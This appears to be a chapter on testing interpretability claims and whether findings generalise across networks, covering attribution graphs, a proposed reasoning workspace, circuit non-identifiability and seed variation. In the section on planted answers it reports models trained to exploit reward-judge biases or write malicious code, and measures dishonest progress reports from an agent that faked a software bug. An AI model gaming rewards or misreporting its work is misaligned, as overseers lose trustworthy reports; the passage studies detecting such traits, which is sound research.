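*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features with probes that used the raw activations, on a large collection of classification tasks. The autoencoder probes did better on some tasks but had no consistent advantage. However, probing only tests whether a known concept can be found, and autoencoders may be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label.

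### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network gets from its input to its output on a single prompt, which a list of features doesn't explain. Suppose a language model completes "The main language of the country whose capital is Lima is" with "Spanish". To make the graph, researchers first train dictionaries of features that stand in for the network's own units. They then run the prompt, note which features are active, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.

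These contributions are normally hard to separate, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Researchers simplify the problem by treating the network as linear for this one prompt, for instance by fixing how much each word draws on the words before it. The input to any feature is then a sum. If the input to a "Peru" feature is 5.0, that might be 3.6 from a "Lima" feature, 0.9 from a "capital city" feature, and 0.5 from parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture. After removing the small contributions, the researchers might be left with a chain from "Lima" to "Peru" to "Spanish".

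Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a language model with 18 layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, they found that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. They also found that the model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it actually adds them. An account of a network's workings can therefore conflict with the network's own description of them.

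An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the network processes one prompt, and it inherits any faults in the dictionary. If the "Peru" feature is a mixture of Peru and Spanish-speaking countries, the two-step chain may not exist. Researchers can test this by intervening in the network itself, for example by replacing the "Peru" feature with one for Brazil and checking whether the answer changes to "Portuguese".

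### Unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They say that Anthropic's Claude models use a small set of internal representations as a workspace for reasoning and for reporting what they are processing, and that routine work, such as continuing a text fluently, mostly bypasses this workspace.

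To find this workspace, they calculated how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect each word's chance of appearing in the output, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. They call the method the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian.

The "spider" direction is strong in the middle layers when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

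They also checked whether the word directions were special. They built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each probe's direction into a word part, which combined a few word directions, and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping along it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers, that rate fell from 28% to 6%. If the remainder had still worked as well as the word part, that would have been strong evidence against the claim that reasoning depends on the workspace.

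The swap in the spider example might change the answer directly, without any intermediate step, if the "spider" direction happens to contain a little of "8". Swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should then work at about the same depth in the network, and that result could undermine the example. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated this test on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Swapping the answer always worked better in that model, so he did not reproduce the evidence for an intermediate step. He suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. His team reproduced several other results,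 but not the ones on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the team made mistakes or the model was weaker. Nanda is still persuaded that some such workspace exists.

The claim about routine work is testable too. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A switch to French would have counted against the claim.

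But this test only works if someone decides beforehand which tasks are routine. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict this for an arbitrary task, and suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on the workspace. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needed the workspace. They also attribute some failed swaps to concepts that no single word stands for. This may well be right, but each case needs independent evidence that the concept has no single word, because otherwise the explanation could be used to excuse any failed swap.

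The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of a workspace in the brain, proposed another test. According to their theory, information enters the workspace all at once, so they suggested showing a model a picture at gradually increasing contrast to see whether the workspace switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Gurnee and colleagues later did something similar with words, by mixing the inputs for two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the mixture smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were usually close to those for one country or the other. A gradual response throughout would have refuted the comparison with the brain, but not the claim that the model reasons with unspoken words.

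### Many circuits for one function

An interpretation can pass a test that its rivals would also pass. For example, a network might compute XOR with two hidden units, $u$ and $v$. Its later layers output the smaller of the two activations, and any output above zero counts as yes.

| Inputs that are on | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

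One researcher says that $u$ detects whether at least one input is on, that $v$ detects whether at least one is off, and that the network outputs yes when both conditions hold. Another says that $u$ detects whether both inputs are on, that $v$ detects whether both are off (each indicated by a value of 2), and that the network outputs yes when neither condition holds. Both accounts fit every row, and further observations of the network on ordinary inputs could not decide between them.

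An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. If we set both $u$ and $v$ to 2, the first account predicts yes and the second predicts no. The network outputs 2, which is a yes. Setting both to 0 also favours the first account. A supporter of the second could object that these combinations never occur in normal use. Researchers have a similar worry that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway that plays no part in the network's usual behaviour.

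In larger networks, even interventions may not rule out all but one account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use a term from statistics and call an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that fits the evidence. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's units as logic gates, as the two researchers did with $u$ and $v$. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

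They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. To test each place, they used activation patching and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one circuit with only one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

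These results show that researchers can't infer how a network produces a behaviour just from finding a circuit that reproduces it. They are less damaging to claims that had to pass harder tests. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits that were sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but didn't test whether the network got worse without them. They recommend stricter criteria that account for the parts an explanation leaves out. Nanda and colleagues' ablations of the network that adds by rotation tested whether the important frequencies were both sufficient and necessary. Simplicity is of limited help, because it didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either.

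### A processor whose workings were known

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, but they usually have no correct answer to compare their conclusions with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried popular neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. They treated it as a model organism on which they could do any experiment.

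Jonas and Kording simulated the chip while it ran three early video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. One of their experiments copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They disabled the transistors one at a time and found some that stopped one game from running but not the others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that happen to matter for that game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some were specialised for Donkey Kong. Other methods also found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip organises its calculations.

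The lesion results were correct and repeatable, and they came from interventions. The mistake would have been to go from "the game fails without this part" to "this part is for the game". Someone who ablates a unit in a language model and finds that only its French gets worse could easily make the same mistake. Running more programs on the chip would have helped, because a transistor supposedly for Donkey Kong would also have mattered for some spreadsheet program.

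### Planted answers and advance predictions

Defenders of interpretability also train networks to have a known hidden trait, then check whether a method can find it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of the automated judges used in training. On ordinary prompts, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". In a model that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

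Nanda found the first of these cases very impressive because researchers had previously worked hard to discover what that model was doing. But he warns that training a trait into a model on purpose may leave unusually obvious traces. For example, the model might represent the trait all the time. Finding such traits is therefore weaker evidence that a method would find one that arose on its own. Failing to find them would be more informative, because a method that misses an obvious trait probably misses subtle ones too.

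Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction by training a new network. If a model reasons with the words it is ready to say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should change how it behaves even without an interruption. They fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about its principles when asked to pause and reflect. They then asked it for a progress report in situations where an agent had faked a software bug, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, its dishonesty rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference.

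The prediction could easily have been wrong, so this was a real test. It was a less severe test of the workspace theory in particular because, as Nanda points out, other ideas about language models could have led someone to try the same training. Removing the words gives more specific support for the theory, although on a second set of situations it undid only part of the improvement.

A different defence is that several explanations can all be true. In the XOR example, "$u$ detects whether at least one input is on" and "$u$ counts the inputs that are on" don't conflict, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. Similarly, if a network contains two circuits that can each do the whole job, a description of either one can be true. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make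 identical predictions. They also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

This defence works for modest claims, such as the claim that a circuit is sufficient or that a feature is useful for steering a model. It doesn't make both researchers' accounts of the XOR network acceptable, because the researchers made opposite predictions about an intervention and one was wrong. It also doesn't justify using an interpretation under conditions where nobody has tested it. Two circuits that produce the same output on every ordinary prompt may produce different outputs on an unusual one, and people who inspect a model for signs of deception are often worried about unusual prompts.

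### What a severe test would require

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in a language model's activations carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb. Before running the experiment, the researcher should say what result would count against the claim. For example, the claim could be judged wrong unless switching from plural to singular along this direction changes "are" to "is" in at least 80% of new sentences, and an equally large change along a random direction rarely does.

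The prediction also has to distinguish the claim from its most plausible rival, that the direction carries the number of the nearest noun. This requires a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet are", because in "The keys are" the subject is also the nearest noun. To establish that the network depends on this direction, the researcher would have to remove it, train a new probe to check that the information is gone, and show that verb agreement fails while other abilities remain intact. Checking the other abilities guards against the Donkey Kong mistake.

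The whole procedure should then fail on a network with random weights. If it finds an equally good direction for subject number there, the result depends more on the words in the sentences than on anything the network learned about grammar.

Finally, the researcher has to report how many directions they tried. A useless direction might have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the researcher tries fifty useless directions and the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. A direction that passed by luck would probably fail a second test on new sentences.

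## Do findings about one trained network hold for others?

Suppose a direction for subject number passes all these tests in one language model. The finding may hold only for that network. If every network trained with the same recipe has such a direction, the finding is about the recipe. If networks trained with very different recipes have one too, it may be about English. However careful the original experiment was, we have to examine other networks to learn which of these is true.

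The other networks may differ from the first only in their random seed, or they may have a different architecture, training data or hyperparameters. They may be much larger, which matters because researchers often experiment on small networks to learn about large ones. Or they may be later models, in which a company has changed the data, size and training all at once.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, start by varying the seed because they assume a new seed is the smallest of these changes. Whatever differs between seeds will probably differ at least as much after a larger change. But a finding that holds across ten seeds won't necessarily hold after a larger change, since it may depend on something all ten networks share, such as their architecture.

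### Same score, different network

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. The rent unit was a small example, because two of its settings gave the same answers for every flat in the city but different answers for flats that nobody had built.

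They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising photographs, and changed only the seed. They then tested all 50 on ordinary held-out photographs and on a public collection of spoiled versions:

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
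| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The standard deviation of the networks' scores, which measures how far a typical network is from the average, was about 20 times as large for pixelated photographs as for ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict its score on pixelated ones. Networks with nearly the same score also made different mistakes. On average, two of them disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and about 51% of a collection showing everyday objects in unusual settings.

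Networks also fail in a more familiar way, by relying on patterns that hold in the training data but not in use. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any network that predicted as well as possible would have used them, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this kind of failure can't explain why networks trained identically except for the seed fail to different extents. Those networks differ because several solutions fit the training data equally well, and the seed determines which one training finds.

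They found the same thing in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten networks that differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on a type not used in training. A hospital that tested one of the ten on its own new camera could not have relied on the result to judge the other nine.

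### Training the same language model again

Researchers have written thousands of papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but most of them examine a small number of published networks. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained it another 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of data.

Sellam and colleagues tested 25 copies of BERT on sentences in which a pronoun might refer to someone with a named occupation, such as a doctor. Accuracy hardly varied between copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. But the correlation between a copy's choices and the actual proportion of women in 60 occupations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this variation came from the small classifier they added for the task, though the seed used to train BERT also contributed a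 lot. One researcher could have concluded that BERT barely uses gender stereotypes and another, with a different copy, that it relies on them heavily, and both would have been right about the copy they tested.

They then trained each network a little further on text in which they had randomly swapped words like "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Because they compared each network with itself before this extra training, most of the variation between seeds cancelled out, and the improvement was clear.

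van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did something similar for language models that write text from left to right. They assembled 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. The individual answers were less so. Agreement between networks of the same size, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, where two networks that guessed would agree a quarter of the time, this corresponds to giving the same answer to about five questions in eight.

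Two of the ten largest networks had a jump in loss during training and ended up clearly worse than the other eight. The average of all ten would describe neither group well, just as averaging the one-spike neurons produced a neuron that fired three spikes. A researcher who trained only three of the ten, chosen at random, would have missed both bad runs nearly half the time.

### Two ways to add

Even when every copy of a network does a task perfectly, the seed can also affect how it does the task, and changes to the recipe can affect this more. The network that adds by rotation was a transformer with ordinary attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours, and in some of them fixed the attention so that every position drew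 equally on all the others. The networks with fixed attention also learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they didn't add by rotation.

A clock face illustrates their method. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies on the same line, extended past the centre towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, since 16 is 4 more than a full turn. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line. A network can therefore add two numbers by averaging their positions and finding the nearest line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the lines cut the circle into slices. They call rotation the Clock algorithm.

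The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that makes it possible to tell the two apart. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. A network that uses this method should be less confident when its two numbers are nearly opposite. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59} \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}$$

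where $k$ is the frequency, as before. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a network with fixed attention to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The reduced network got only 33% of sums right, but with three circles it got 91%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention at every strength between fixed and normal. As the strength increased, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among deeper networks the share was between 6 and 12%. These figures depend on a strict definition of a circle and on the range of settings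 they tried. They left the other methods mostly unexplained.

These findings refute the general claim that transformers add by rotation, but they don't undermine Nanda's ablations, which tested an account of one network. A narrower claim about transformers with ordinary attention and a certain width may still be true. The vaguer claim that networks often use circles to add covers both algorithms.

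### What recurs

Two networks can give the same answers by different steps, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. They can also store the same information in different units. Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that have the same function in different networks.

Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 networks trained from different random seeds and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it best. The best of thousands of matches will look fairly good by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. By this measure, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized network had close counterparts, compared with about 4% in the small network. They acknowledge that their threshold for a close counterpart was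 arbitrary.

The neurons that did recur usually had a clear function. One responded to medical text, another responded when the previous token contained a comma, and a third made the network less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five networks through training and found that over 80% of such neurons still had their counterparts at later stages, and that ablating them raised the loss significantly. So a minority of neurons may be worth cataloguing across networks, while a finding about any other neuron applies only to the network it came from. The networks needn't differ deeply, though, because they could use the same directions in their activations but divide them among units differently.

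In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder claim that as image and text networks get larger, their overall representations increasingly treat the same things as similar, and that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One way to measure this similarity uses photographs with captions. For a photograph of a beach, researchers can find the ten photographs that a vision network represents most similarly, and then the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the beach photograph's caption. If four of the ten captions belong to photographs in the first set, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 photographs, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01.

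Other measures compare all the distances at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these measures give large networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, recalculating the best match, and counting only the similarity beyond what shuffled captions produced. After this correction, the convergence of overall distances largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. They therefore propose that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

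Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend. In one family of language models, similarity increased with model size, with a trend of 0.68, but correcting the best match over all layers changed the trend to −0.85. When they chose one layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that the wider convergence remains an open question.

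They also discuss a study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap between neighbours collapsed when the test included more photographs. They argue that this happened partly because the ten nearest of 1,000 photographs are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the related point that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they use near or distant items.

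Even full agreement between networks wouldn't show that they had found the structure of reality. Networks trained on similar data could agree because they learned the same quirks of that data, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. The modest version of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a similar statistical model of whatever produced their data, doesn't require that inference.

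The broadest regularity is that different networks' predictions change in similar ways during training. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, training rule, hyperparameters and random seed. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 sets of predictions for the same 50,000 photographs. Describing one set takes 450,000 numbers, but a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure of the distances between the sets, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined that path. Paths still differed by architecture, but changing the training rule made little difference.

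This is good evidence that a theory of training could ignore many details, at least for classifying images. But the map showed predictions on the training photographs, which most of the networks ended up classifying nearly perfectly. On new photographs, the typical error ranged from under 10% for a large convolutional network to about 40% for the simplest architecture, so we can't tell from the shared path which recipe will generalise. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the path has few dimensions because the task has few dimensions. If so, the finding is as much about the photographs as about the networks.

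*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that different systems have come to share more behaviour as practitioners have settled on the same best practices. This may be a reason for caution, because agreement between networks with similar architectures and data is weaker evidence about networks in general.

### Larger and later networks

Scaling laws show that some quantities carry over from small networks to large ones, but reliability may not. In *PolyPythias*, two runs failed, both at the largest size. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes failed, so training a small network many times would not have revealed the problem. Larger size also did not remove the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found among image networks. They tested 30 copies of a larger, more accurate network. The copies shared most of their training and differed only in fine-tuning, yet they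 varied more than the smaller networks on photographs with altered contrast, though less on pixelated ones.

van der Wal and colleagues also used probes to follow what the networks learned about grammar and meaning. The curves for different sizes had correlations of 0.94 or more. Curves that all rise early and then level off will correlate well anyway, so this is only moderately strong evidence that small networks are a guide to large ones. They report similar phases at similar times in networks like BERT, and similar trajectories in the older LSTMs, which suggests that rough facts about the order of learning can outlast an architecture.

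A claim about later models is a prediction, since those models don't exist yet and may have a new architecture, as linguists who studied LSTMs found. Researchers could write down what they expect of the next model and check it when the model comes out. If they instead wait and then look for anything that carried over, they will probably find something, so finding it would be weak evidence that their claim holds in general.

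### Comparing two recipes

A claim that one training recipe is better than another is about two classes of networks, and tuning one recipe more than the other can easily reverse the result. Suppose an old recipe scores 80 with the usual step size and 84 with its best one. A new recipe scores 78 with the usual step size, but its inventors try twenty others and reach 83. They report that the new recipe is better because 83 beats 80. The same search would have raised the old recipe's score to 84 and put it ahead.

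This has happened with real networks. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used the same automatic search to tune several architectures for predicting text, and found that standard LSTMs outperformed newer designs that had seemed better. Lazy networks may be a similar case, because theorists had usually trained them with a simpler rule than the networks they were compared with.

Searching for the best settings also favors lucky runs. If twenty settings are equally good and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score from one run of each will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same search, followed by runs of the chosen settings with new seeds.

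Even then, a handful of runs may not be enough. Suppose five networks from an old recipe recognise 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23% of pixelated photographs, and five from a new recipe recognise 19, 20, 22, 23 and 25%. The averages are 19.8 and 21.8, and the standard deviation on each side is 2.4 points, the same as D'Amour and colleagues found. The uncertainty in the difference, called its standard error, is

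$$2.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.5$$

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the new recipe might be worse. If its true advantage were 2 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 24 runs of each recipe. On ordinary photographs, where the standard deviation is 0.1 points, five runs would be plenty.

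Training more networks can't make up for a small test. Sellam and colleagues compared their brief extra training on swapped pronouns with training BERT on such text from the start. With 25 networks for each recipe, the correlation with real occupations was 0.26 for the first and 0.19 for the second. But the test had only 60 occupations, so a difference this size could still have been chance ($p = 0.13$). When they treated those 60 as the only occupations of interest, the result looked convincing ($p = 0.005$), but it no longer applied to occupations in general.

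### Saying which networks a claim is about

Rosenblatt's genotypic approach, which studied the class of networks generated by a set of rules, already had the right form. For modern networks, those rules are the training recipe and the range over which its settings may vary. A claim about one recipe needs testing on several random seeds, and a claim about transformers in general also needs testing across architectures and hyperparameters. Zhong and colleagues set a good example by drawing the network's width and the strength of its attention at random from stated ranges.

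The report should then give the spread along with the average, and describe any runs that failed. Readers know what to expect of a 26th network if they are told that "accuracy was 62.6%, and the correlation with gender ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across 25 seeds." If networks in the class use different methods, the report should give the number that use each.

Few people can afford to train the largest models repeatedly. *PolyPythias* stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. It mentions ten runs of a network with 7 billion parameters, but other researchers can't examine the intermediate versions. Someone who has studied a single large model can still publish a claim about that model. Beyond that model, the claim is known to hold only for the smaller networks on which the researcher has checked it, and is a prediction about any others.
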